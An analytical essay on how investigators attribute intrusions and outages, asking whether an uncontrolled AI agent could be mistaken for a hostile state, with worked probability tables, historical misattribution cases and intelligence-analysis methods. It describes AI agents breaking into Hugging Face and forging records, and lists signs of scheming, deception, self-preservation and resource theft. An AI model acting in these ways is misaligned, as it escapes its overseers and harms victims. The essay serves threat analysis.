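Suppose a company finds an intruder that worked on dozens of systems at once, never paused, took nothing it could sell and made no demand. It used stolen passwords, so the analysts rule out a technical fault. To keep the arithmetic simple, they consider only criminals, a hostile state and an uncontrolled AI. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

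The analysts give each explanation a prior probability, then estimate how often it would produce traces like these. They multiply the two to get a weight for each explanation, then divide each weight by the total, 0.054, to get the explanation's final probability.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of these traces | Weight | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 26% |
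| A hostile state | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.028 | 52% |
| An uncontrolled AI | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 | 22% |

The traces are six times more likely if an AI was responsible than if a state was, but the state is still the more likely source because it was 14 times more likely before the traces were considered. An analyst who names the state is not making a mistake, because it is the best single answer, but has only about an even chance of being right.

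Now suppose the company is in a country close to war. The analysts raise the state's prior to 0.60 and lower the criminals' to 0.38, leaving the AI at 0.02. In a second version of each calculation, they never think of an AI.

| Situation | State, with AI on the list | State, with AI left off | AI, when on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 52% | 67% | 22% |
| Crisis | 75% | 89% | 15% |

The crisis raises the estimated probability that the state was responsible by 23 percentage points, although the analysts have learned nothing new about the intrusion. Some increase is justified, since states probably hack one another more when war is near. Leaving the AI off the list of suspects is harder to defend, because it gives the AI a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Together, the two changes raise the probability that the state was responsible from 50% to 89%, and an official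 might well treat that as settled.

The analysts could suspect that an explanation is missing, because none of those on their list fits well. With the AI off the list, they should have expected traces like these only about 4% of the time in calm conditions and 7% in a crisis. They may not notice the poor fit, because the final probabilities always add up to 100%. A poor fit doesn't prove that an explanation is missing, since any incident looks unlikely when described in enough detail. But if the fit is much worse than it was in the team's solved cases, the list may be incomplete.

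The example shows that a sound method can produce a confident wrong answer, but not how often this happens, because nobody knows the real prior for an uncontrolled AI or how distinctive its traces would be. If an agent were only as likely as a state to leave these traces, the probability that it was responsible would be under 5% in calm conditions, and analysts would have little reason to pursue that explanation.

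### Teenagers, a laboratory and hacked cameras

In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq in a dispute over weapons inspections, intruders broke into unclassified US military computers. The investigation became known as Solar Sunrise, after the computers' Solaris operating system. Some of the traffic had passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the American deployment. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

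Investigators traced the connections through several internet providers to two teenagers in California, whose homes the FBI searched on 25 February. Their mentor was Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old Israeli. Iraq had been a reasonable suspect given the timing, but the evidence the intruders left did little to distinguish Iraq from a hobbyist, because they used a publicly known flaw and anyone could route traffic through the Emirates.

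The investigation took about three weeks, which was quick for the time. Even so, the search came two days after the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, reached an agreement in Baghdad that averted the bombing. If his talks had failed, the bombing could have begun while officials still suspected Iraq of the intrusions.

The anthrax letters of 2001 took much longer to explain. Somebody posted them in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September, with notes that threatened America and Israel and praised Allah. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Suspicion soon fell on al-Qaeda and on Iraq, which had once produced anthrax as a weapon. In late October, ABC News reported that tests had found bentonite, an additive linked to the Iraqi programme. The White House denied the report, and later tests did not support it.

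The bacteria belonged to the Ames strain, which was widely used in American research, and by November the FBI was publicly describing the sender as a lone man familiar with the part of New Jersey where the letters were posted. Investigators spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had nothing to do with the letters and later won a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2008 they concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland.

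Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A committee of the US National Research Council found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised the FBI's statistical methods. The evidence that the anthrax came from an American laboratory is much stronger than the evidence that Ivins was responsible.

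If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from a defensive programme run by the same government that was looking for a foreign attacker. An AI agent that escaped from a domestic developer would put investigators in a similar position. They might take years to find the source but still clear the foreign suspect within weeks, as the FBI largely did, which matters more for avoiding a war.

On 21 October 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. Washington had accused Russia of election-related hacking two weeks earlier, and some people suspected Russia again. The attack traffic came from a large network of hacked cameras and other household devices. In 2020 a person who had been a minor at the time pleaded guilty to taking part, and prosecutors said the target had been Sony's PlayStation gaming network. The damage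 to Dyn's other customers was a side effect.

People remember these cases because the first suspicion was wrong, so the cases are weak evidence of how often such suspicions are right. In all of them, the true culprit was also familiar. Investigators in 1998 already knew that teenagers broke into military computers, but before 2026, investigators looking for an uncontrolled AI would have had almost no cases to draw on.

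### The American outages of November 2026

Several large American computer systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026, and the companies and agencies involved attributed most of the failures to separate technical causes.

| Date | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email and workplace services | A software defect introduced in July |
| 13 November | Air traffic communications, which stopped departures nationwide | A newly installed device that flooded an old network with data |
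| 16 November | Some transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines departures | Equipment problems |
| 17 November | Some Apple services | An internal update |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's classified internal network | Maintenance, apparently to patch a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites |

Microsoft's explanation was the most detailed. According to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), the company said a routine change had sent extra traffic to servers with the hidden defect when about 14% of capacity was already out of use. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to others and overwhelmed those too, until more than 80% were unresponsive. A failure that spreads from server to server could easily look like an attack to an outside observer.

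Officials denied an attack almost at once. On the day of the flight stoppage, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there had been no cyberattack and that officials were "still working through that process", as Cybernews' *US transport chief reveals reason for national ground stop* (2026) reports. The next day, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) head Bryan Bedford said there was no evidence of anything malicious or related to AI. On 18 November, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and not a state-sponsored attack. An FBI official told the same hearing that the FBI had found no sign of malicious activity, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*.

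In the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'*, Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asks how companies that didn't yet know the cause could know that it wasn't an attack. His objection is fair for the first day. An organisation can sometimes check for unauthorised logins and changes and rule out an attack before it finds the fault, but those checks take time, and the first denials came within hours.

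Mullin also suggested AI as a cause. On Fox News on 16 November, he said with "98% certainty" that the country was not seeing a cyberattack, and passed on a theory from someone in the technology industry whom he would not identify. According to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026), the theory was that AI programs had been rewriting code in older systems and that each fix had caused further changes until the systems were overwhelmed. Mullin published no evidence for it.

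Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026) found the theory convincing because the FAA had greatly expanded its use of an AI planning tool, SMART, three days before the flight stoppage. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said SMART played no part. It is always reasonable to suspect new software, but large organisations change something almost every week, so there is nearly always a recent change to blame.

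Mullin ruled out an attack partly because nobody had claimed responsibility. That is evidence against activists who want publicity, but not against a spy, and an uncontrolled AI agent would have no reason to claim responsibility. He also said investigators could see no "footprints" of an intruder entering or leaving, which is better evidence, although its value depends on how thoroughly they had looked.

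### What people believed, and what inquiries found

Many Americans didn't accept the official account. In a survey of 1,050 likely voters, taken mostly after the congressional hearing and published in Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, 46% thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28% thought they were a coincidence and 26% weren't sure. The reported answers didn't include an AI acting on its own, which the analysts in the example also left off their list, so a respondent who suspected one would have had to choose another answer.

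The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust* reports that shoppers bought so much food, water and batteries that analysts raised their price target for Costco's shares. Dalia Al-Aqidi's *America's outages expose a crisis of trust* describes false warnings of a national blackout spreading online. Some of the suspicion of AI may have been spread deliberately, since Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* cites reports that automated accounts were promoting the theory that AI caused the outages.

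The strongest argument for a common cause was the number of failures. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that so many in a week were very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the cybersecurity agency CISA had compared that week with the previous 52 and found outages up only "a little bit", according to Rob Karas, an official quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). After two very large failures, journalists were probably reporting smaller ones that they would normally have ignored. Karas counted outages, not their size, so his figures don't show that the week was normal in every way.

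Later findings about the flight stoppage supported the technical explanation. The contractor L3Harris (2026) announced on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible after an old copper line was replaced with fibre, and that messages had flooded the network. Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a technician had forced a change through without knowing the fibre line had a fault, as Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports. The manufacturer says the device worked as configured, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

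The FAA and the two companies all had interests to protect. The FAA was asking for billions of dollars to replace old equipment, and each company had reason to blame someone else's work. But an outside attacker or a runaway AI would have been a better excuse for any of them, and none offered it. That makes their shared account of a technical fault more believable, even though they disagree about who was responsible.

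AI may still have contributed indirectly to some of the other outages. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton linked the NSA's trouble to patching, and that unnamed people told reporters most of the outages seemed to come from a rush to fix flaws with AI. Senator Mark Warner similarly argued that AI finds flaws so quickly that organisations must patch many old systems at once. This explanation fits the NSA case better than the flight stoppage or Microsoft's defect. It also involves people deciding to install updates, not an AI escaping control.

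The November outages count against part of the scenario, because officials first suspected a malfunction rather than a hostile state, and the published evidence suggests that they were right. A cabinet member also named AI on national television within five days of the first outage, so the idea was not unthinkable. But he was describing authorised software that was badly matched to old systems, not an agent breaking in. His remark also shows that people can blame AI too early, just as they can blame a state too early.

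Conditions were again easier than in a crisis. The outages came from organisations inside one country, and the government had strong reasons to reassure the public. Even so, 18 days passed between the flight stoppage and Bedford's testimony about the technician. A government that believed war was near might have interpreted the first day's confusion very differently.

### Whether 2026 has changed the odds

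After the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, analysts have good reason to start with a higher probability that an uncontrolled AI is responsible for unexplained activity than they did a year ago. The size of the increase should depend on the target, because the known agents mostly went after things connected with their tests. These cases are therefore better evidence about the next intrusion at a software company than about a failure at a port or a power station.

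In the example, a state had only a 10% chance of leaving the observed traces, but that figure should rise as states automate their campaigns. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, repeats the crisis calculation with a higher prior for the AI, a higher chance that a state would leave such traces, or both. Where the AI's prior rises to 10%, the other two priors fall in proportion.

| Prior for an uncontrolled AI | If a state had a 10% chance of leaving these traces | If a state had a 30% chance |
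|---|---|---|
| 2% | State 75%, AI 15% | State 90%, AI 6% |
| 10% | State 45%, AI 49% | State 71%, AI 26% |

If the prior probability that an AI was responsible rose to 10%, that alone would make the AI the leading suspect, though narrowly, even in a crisis. If states' operations have also come to look more like an AI agent's, the state is nearly as strong a suspect as it was at the start. Both changes seem to be under way, but nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

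False alarms could lead officials to see AI as an unlikely cause again. Mullin's theory looked weak after L3Harris published its findings. The White House had already told other officials to take over explaining the outages, according to The Daily Beast's openly hostile *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon's Outage Chaos*. An official who remembers this may want firm proof before suggesting that an AI is responsible.

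The events of 2026 have probably made the scenario less likely in ordinary conditions, mainly because victims now have a reason to ask AI developers about an unexplained agent. Asking takes little effort, even if an AI seems an unlikely cause. The events have probably reduced the risk less in a military standoff, when suspicion of the rival would be much stronger. Senator Chuck Schumer's call, after the November outages, for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation might help there. The official explanation in November was malfunction, but in a standoff it would more likely be an enemy attack.

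## Errors of intelligence analysis that would hide an uncontrolled AI

An analyst who weighs the evidence correctly can still blame a state for something an AI did, because the state was the more likely suspect to begin with. Analysts also make mistakes in reasoning. Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes many of these mistakes and how they lead governments to misread one another. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) uses laboratory experiments to explain the errors of analysts at the CIA, where he had worked. Several of these errors could keep an uncontrolled AI off the list of suspects, or near the bottom of it.

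### Fixed preconceptions

A preconception is fixed when analysts use it to interpret new evidence but no longer test it against that evidence. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This belief, later known as "the concept", came partly from a well-placed Egyptian source. It had once been accurate, but in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had.

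By early October 1973, the Egyptian and Syrian armies had massed near the ceasefire lines. Israeli analysts attributed the Egyptian build-up to an exercise and the Syrian one to fear of an Israeli attack, since Israel had shot down about a dozen Syrian planes in September. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, wrote two reports arguing that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on. On the night of 4 October, Soviet families began leaving Egypt and Syria. Analysts had no good explanation for this, yet the next day military intelligence still rated war as unlikely. Both countries attacked on the afternoon of 6 October.

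Each explanation was plausible on its own. Jervis argues that fitting new facts to an established theory is often sensible, because nobody could get work done if every odd report reopened every question. But people notice when evidence fits their view and seldom ask whether it would fit another equally well. An army gathering for an exercise looks much like one gathering for war. Israel had also mobilised that spring for an attack that never came, so the analysts who had doubted that alarm were more persuasive in October.

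Heuer describes an experiment that helps explain why early beliefs last. Researchers showed people a blurred picture and slowly brought it into focus. People who started with a very blurred version needed a clearer picture to recognise the object than people who started with a less blurred one, apparently because they had already formed wrong guesses. The first analysts to work on an intrusion start with the least clear evidence, so a fresh team given the evidence collected since then might recognise an AI agent sooner than they would.

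In a standoff, analysts would hold a settled belief that the rival's hackers are inside their country's networks. Like the Israeli concept, this belief would often be true, and they could make almost any intrusion fit it. Even if the same intruder turned up in the rival's own networks, they could call that a diversion. To guard against this, they could write down in advance which findings would count against the rival's involvement.

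After the war, Israel created a small unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas took Israel by surprise, so an official dissenter does not guarantee that anyone will act on the dissent.

### Mirror imaging

Heuer explains mirror imaging as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. An analyst who doesn't know what a foreign leader will do assumes the leader will do what would seem sensible in the analyst's own country.

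On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. They saw the military advantage of doing so, but thought it would depart from Soviet practice and be far riskier than anything Moscow had tried. The first missiles had already arrived, and an American spy plane photographed them on 14 October.

Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later defended it by arguing that the real mistake was the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's. Kent's analysts had correctly judged that the missiles would provoke a dangerous American reaction, and could not believe that Khrushchev would fail to see this. Kent's defence describes mirror imaging. Khrushchev may have misjudged the risk, but the analysts' job was to predict what he would decide, even if he decided badly.

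Cuba is only a partial example, because the estimate also relied on past Soviet behavior. Putting oneself in the other side's place can also give the right answer. John McCone, the CIA's director, had suspected since August that missiles were coming, because he thought nobody would install so many anti-aircraft weapons in Cuba without something important to protect.

American analysts made a similar mistake before India's nuclear tests of May 1998. India's new ruling party had promised to consider nuclear weapons, but American officials expected it to drop the idea once it faced the likely consequences. An official review blamed the assumption that everyone thinks like Americans. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of Heuer's book, warns especially about assumptions about another country's national interest and recommends checking whether different assumptions would change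 the conclusion.

That check may not go far enough with an uncontrolled AI agent, because the analyst would still be looking for a country with interests. If an agent like those that broke into Hugging Face entered an electricity company's forecasting system for its spare computing power, an analyst could easily think of reasons a rival would want access before a war.

Jervis identifies a related habit of seeing other governments' behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. In the opening scenario, a port and an electricity operator in different countries have trouble on the same night. If a third site also failed, an analyst might infer a planned campaign, even though copies of an agent could have caused the pattern without ever communicating with each other. A government might also privately warn its rival to stop, receive no reply, see the intrusions continue, and wrongly conclude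 that the rival was determined to go on.

Analysts who suspect an AI can still fall into mirror imaging by assuming it has human motives. For example, they might expect it to hide, and so rule out an AI when an intruder leaves obvious traces.

### Failures of imagination

A failure of imagination happens when analysts don't consider a real possibility, or when nobody works out what it would look like. The 9/11 Commission called this the most important failure behind the 2001 attacks.

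Before September 11, some people had imagined similar attacks. In 1995 a terrorist suspect in the Philippines told police about an idea for crashing a plane into the CIA's headquarters. In August 2001 an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis told headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center. But the CIA's counterterrorism centre had never analysed how terrorists might use a hijacked airliner as a weapon. The 9/11 Commission thought such an analysis would have shown that the plotters needed pilots, and that agencies should watch for suspects learning to fly large jets. It therefore wanted governments to make imagination a routine part of intelligence analysis.

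One objection is that such signs look clear only afterwards. Roberta Wohlstetter had argued this in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She found that American officials had plenty of signals of the Japanese attack, but these arrived among a mass of irrelevant or misleading information, which she called noise. The commission quoted her and accepted the point. Heuer adds that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how foreseeable it was, even when warned about this tendency.

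The claim that officials should have predicted the attack depends partly on hindsight. The narrower complaint about the missing analysis does not, because somebody could have drawn up a list of warning signs in 2000 without knowing that the attack would happen. Somebody could draw up a similar list now for an uncontrolled AI. Such an AI is no longer hard to imagine, since a cabinet member went on television in November 2026 and blamed AI for outages. But there may still be no description of how it would behave in a port or a power company, and nobody whose job is to look for it. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research organisation, ran two crisis exercises that included some loss of control over AI. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who work there, the exercises confirmed that policymakers knew little about what such an incident could involve.

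An experiment described by Heuer suggests that adding "other" to the list of suspects would not be enough to account for an uncontrolled AI. Researchers gave people a list of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how likely each one was. When the researchers removed several common causes from the list, people should have moved all of that probability to "other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

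### The danger of imagining too much

American intelligence agencies made the opposite error in October 2002, when they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Because Iraq had deceived earlier inspectors, analysts had treated a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, so almost nothing could have changed their minds.

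In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis concluded that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have reversed their judgement. He also found that hardly anyone had seriously considered that Saddam Hussein had got rid of the weapons but did not want Iran to know, which now seems to be the truth.

Investigators could also wrongly blame an uncontrolled AI, which would benefit a state caught spying. If they believed a clever AI was at work, they could read clean logs as proof that it had erased its tracks, and any resemblance to a state's hackers as imitation. Officials embarrassed by missing one rogue AI might then see others everywhere, just as failing to foresee the September 11 attacks made analysts reluctant to play down a threat in 2002.

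### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's best-known remedy is analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. Analysts make a table of the evidence and every explanation they can think of, and assess how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. They remove evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Finally, they check how far the result depends on a few items, report how likely the alternatives are, and say what future events would change their view.

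The table below applies the method to an invented intrusion at a port during a standoff. A score of 0 means the observation is consistent with the explanation or neutral, −1 means it is inconsistent, and −2 means it is very inconsistent.

| Observation | Rival state | Criminals | Malfunction | Uncontrolled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody or something logged in with stolen passwords | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
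| It changed its approach seconds after each error, on forty machines at once | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Two weeks later, nobody has demanded money | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The port's scheduling system failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some traffic came from a server that the rival's hackers once used | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| **Total** | **0** | **−2** | **−6** | **−1** |

The rival state comes out ahead in the table, but the case against it is weak because only the server distinguishes it from an uncontrolled AI. If another customer had rented the server since, or the agent had taken it over, the two explanations would score the same. The scheduling failure, which would probably alarm ministers most, scores 0 in every column. It might have a separate cause, because a faulty update could have stopped the system while an intruder happened to be inside. In that case, a malfunction would explain the failure but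 not the passwords. Analysts should therefore look for evidence that could separate the two leading explanations, such as an intercepted order or an AI developer's records.

The scoring counts only evidence against an explanation, which is a serious flaw. Rapid adaptation on forty machines might be several times more likely from an AI agent than from a state's hackers, but both explanations score 0 because it contradicts neither. The method also ignores how common each kind of intruder is. Analysts can use such a table to decide which evidence to check next, but not to estimate how likely each explanation is.

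### Whether the method works

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer's chapter on the method, calls it "surprisingly effective" and proven. The experiments give it much less support.

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) tested how people weigh evidence about the explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989, which investigators had to attribute to either an accident or sabotage. They gave 24 employees of a research company 60 pieces of evidence in four batches. After each batch, the participants divided 100 points among three explanations: two possible accidents and an incendiary device planted by a crew member. Half of the participants used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Participants rarely mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favour, but they gave more weight to evidence for the explanations they already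 preferred.

ACH reduced this bias only among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts. In that group, the correlation between participants' earlier confidence in an explanation and their later ratings of the evidence was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among people with analytic experience, the correlation was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each of these groups had only five or seven people, so even the reduction among people without analytic experience needs to be replicated.

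A later trial randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use ACH or work as they liked. They used 12 clues to judge how likely a man was to belong to each of four fictional tribes. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The ACH group's answers were also slightly less accurate, though neither difference was statistically significant. It was much better at recognising which clues were useful, but this did not improve its final probabilities.

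Simple arithmetic helped more. Adjusting each analyst's answers to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers brought the reduction to 61%. Averaging random guesses cut their error by a similar amount, so most of the gain from averaging didn't come from pooling the analysts' knowledge. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved their ranking of the four tribes, which averaging random guesses couldn't do.

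Real evidence is vaguer than the clues in that trial. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates reports that used words such as "likely" and came from sources of varying reliability. ACH again brought no advantage. Its users also tended to count uninformative evidence in favour of an explanation. An analyst told that there is a 50% chance that a server belongs to the rival might wrongly treat this as evidence that the rival is responsible. Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment in which ACH users counted two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. Analysts could easily make the same mistake when several hacking tools come in one package.

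Confirmation bias, which ACH is meant to correct, may be less common than Heuer believed. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues taught ACH to some of 191 law students and gave the rest general information about bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him. In another study, of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, about two-thirds weighed the evidence for and against each explanation, and about a fifth relied solely on supporting evidence. However, both studies used short exercises, and no participant had publicly accused a foreign government.

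The experiments also mostly gave participants the explanations to compare, so they are weak evidence that filling in a matrix helps analysts add a missing explanation, which is the benefit that matters most here. A security team could get that benefit without a matrix by printing "uncontrolled AI" on its incident form. A small drawback is that people tend to give a possibility more probability when a list names it separately, so analysts would need to check that their probabilities still added up to 100%.

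Heuer suggests another exercise that would suit this scenario, in which analysts imagine that a perfect source has told them their main assumption is false and then explain how that could be. A team told that the rival had nothing to do with the intrusion would have to name other possible intruders and say what traces each would leave. The exercise takes perhaps an hour, though it seems to have been tested even less than Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH).

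### Warning signs, and who can see them

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies kept lists of signs that an enemy was preparing to attack, such as troop movements. In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted this approach to loss of control over AI. They distinguish indicators, the behaviour to watch for, from indications, the documented cases of it. The approach may not transfer perfectly, because the American military defines an indicator by what it reveals about "the intention or capability of an adversary", and an AI agent that causes an outage by accident has not prepared for it.

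The paper proposes seven indicators and describes signs of each, mostly as seen by the people who build or run the system. The last column covers what the victim of an intrusion could see.

| Indicator | Signs for the developer or operator | What an outside victim might see |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming (secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply) | Missing or inconsistent reasoning records, invented justifications | Nothing |
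| Manipulation (exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight) | Behaviour that changes with the target | Persuasive messages to its own staff, which look like ordinary fraud |
| Deception (creating false beliefs) | Different answers in tests and in real use | False identities, but not whether anyone ordered them |
| Self-preservation (avoiding shutdown or correction) | Hidden errors, disabled shutdown controls | An intruder that returns after removal, as human hackers also do |
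| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unusual connections, requests for permissions, data leaving the network | Stolen passwords, data or computing power |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training) | Success in training, harm in new situations | Damage with no clear purpose |
| Model and behaviour drift (gradual loss of safe behaviour) | Unrecorded changes to the model | Nothing |

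The sign of an uncontrolled AI that a victim can most easily notice is the theft of resources, but it is also the least distinctive. The most distinctive signs depend on comparing what the system did with what its operators wanted, and only the operators know both. In July 2026, for example, the forged command records were in OpenAI's files, which Hugging Face could not see.

Stealing computing power, returning after removal, and causing damage that benefits nobody are each weak signs that an intruder is an uncontrolled AI, but together they could be useful evidence. A state could also do all three, so they would justify contacting AI developers but not ruling out the rival state.

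The paper also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, while Level 4 involves widespread incidents in real use, several indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm. The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale because it began in a controlled test but caused damage at another company. A government that relied on the levels could have kept treating the agents as a laboratory matter while they were inside another company's network.

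## Disputed blame in recent tension between the great powers

Since 2022, pipelines, cables, airports and a power grid in Europe have failed or shut down while relations with Russia were very bad. The United States and China have also accused each other of hacking vital systems. Officials often had to comment before they knew the cause or could prove it.

| Case | First suspicion | Later finding | Time between them |
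|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Stream gas pipelines, September 2022 | Russia, or the United States and Britain | German prosecutors accuse a Ukrainian team | Five months to the first press reports, four years to a trial |
| Balticconnector gas pipeline, October 2023 | Russia | The anchor of a Hong Kong-flagged ship | About two weeks |
| Estlink 2 power cable, December 2024 | Russia | The anchor of an oil tanker; intent still disputed | One day to find the ship |
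| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | A cyberattack by nobody in particular | Loss of voltage control | Seven weeks to the first official report |
| Copenhagen Airport, September 2025 | Russian drones | Police cannot say whether there were any drones | Nine months |
| Volt Typhoon hacking, made public in May 2023 | China | China still denies it publicly | Unresolved |

### The Nord Stream explosions

On 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which ran under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. The next day Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, called the explosions a Russian terrorist attack. Radosław Sikorski, a former Polish foreign minister, posted a picture of the escaping gas with the words "Thank you, USA". Vladimir Putin soon blamed the "Anglo-Saxons", meaning the United States and Britain.

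Western governments were more careful. NATO called the explosions sabotage but named nobody. DC News' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream* (2026), a Romanian report based on BBC coverage, says the West suspected Moscow but did not blame it directly. Russia had cut off gas through Nord Stream 1 weeks earlier, and suspicious Russian naval movements had been reported. But a Russian state company owned most of the pipelines, and Washington had opposed them for years, so motive alone was weak evidence of who was responsible.

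Some governments also knew of another suspect. In June 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that, three months before the explosions, a European intelligence service had warned the CIA of a Ukrainian plan to attack the pipelines, and that the CIA had told Germany. Neither the US nor Germany mentioned the warning publicly while commentators were blaming Russia. They may have doubted that the plan had gone ahead, or wanted to protect their source or Ukraine. Press reports of a pro-Ukrainian group first appeared in March 2023.

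Denmark and Sweden closed their investigations into the Nord Stream sabotage in 2024, but Germany continued its own. German prosecutors say a team used forged documents to rent a yacht in Rostock and planted at least four bombs 70 to 80 metres down, according to KSAT's *A former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over sabotage of Nord Stream* (2026). Investigators found traces of underwater explosives on the yacht. The alleged leader, Serhii Kuznetsov, a former Ukrainian officer, went on trial in Hamburg on 14 October 2026. Two weeks later the court rejected his lawyers' argument that military secrecy made a fair trial impossible.

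Serhii Kuznetsov denies involvement in the Nord Stream attack, and his lawyers say the evidence doesn't connect him to it. Outlook India's *Who Is Serhii Kuznetsov, The Ukrainian Ex-Officer On Trial Over Nord Stream?* (2026) notes that the court has found enough evidence for a trial but has not determined his guilt. Prosecutors allege that Ukrainian state agencies ordered the attack, which President Volodymyr Zelensky denies. According to media reports cited in Anews' *German court orders Nord Stream sabotage trial of former Ukrainian officer* (2026), the army chief at the time, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, oversaw the operation without Zelensky's knowledge. If that is true, Zelensky could have believed his initial denial even though it was wrong.

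### Anchors on the seabed

The Balticconnector, a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, lost pressure on 8 October 2023. Two days later Finland's president, Sauli Niinistö, said that "external activity" had probably caused the damage, but did not name a country. Many people suspected Russia, and Putin called the suspicion rubbish. NATO sent more patrols to the Baltic. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, suggested closing the sea to shipping if Russia proved responsible.

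By 24 October, Finnish police had recovered an anchor near the pipeline and linked it to the *Newnew Polar Bear*, a Hong Kong-flagged container ship. Investigators had identified the ship within about two weeks, but it was much harder to establish whether anyone meant to break the pipeline. China later said that the ship had caused the damage by accident in a storm, and Estonia's defence minister publicly doubted this account. Hong Kong charged the captain with criminal damage in 2025.

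An anchor cut the Estlink 2 power cable and four data cables on 25 December 2024, and Finnish forces boarded the tanker *Eagle S* the next day. It had left the Russian port of Ust-Luga, and European officials said it belonged to the "shadow fleet" that Russia uses to export oil despite sanctions. Prosecutors accuse the crew of dragging an anchor along the seabed for about 90 kilometres, according to TASR's *Odvolací súd potvrdil jurisdikciu Fínska v prípade tankera Eagle S* (2026), a Slovak report. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that American and European intelligence officials were coming to see the recent cable breaks as accidents by poorly trained crews on badly maintained ships. By then NATO had started a new patrol mission.

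Finland charged the captain and two officers of the tanker Eagle S with sabotage and interference with telecommunications. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction and attributed the cable damage to negligence rather than sabotage, according to ABC Color's *Tribunal de apelación de Finlandia ordena reabrir el juicio contra el petrolero* (2026). An appeals court disagreed about jurisdiction in August 2026 and sent the case back, according to Martin's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (2026). The appeals court held that the alleged crimes took place in Finland because the damage affected Finnish power and telecommunications. The three men have left the country. Finland's Supreme Court could still hear an appeal, according to ERR's *Eagle S-i juhtum jõudis tagasi Soome kohtusse*.

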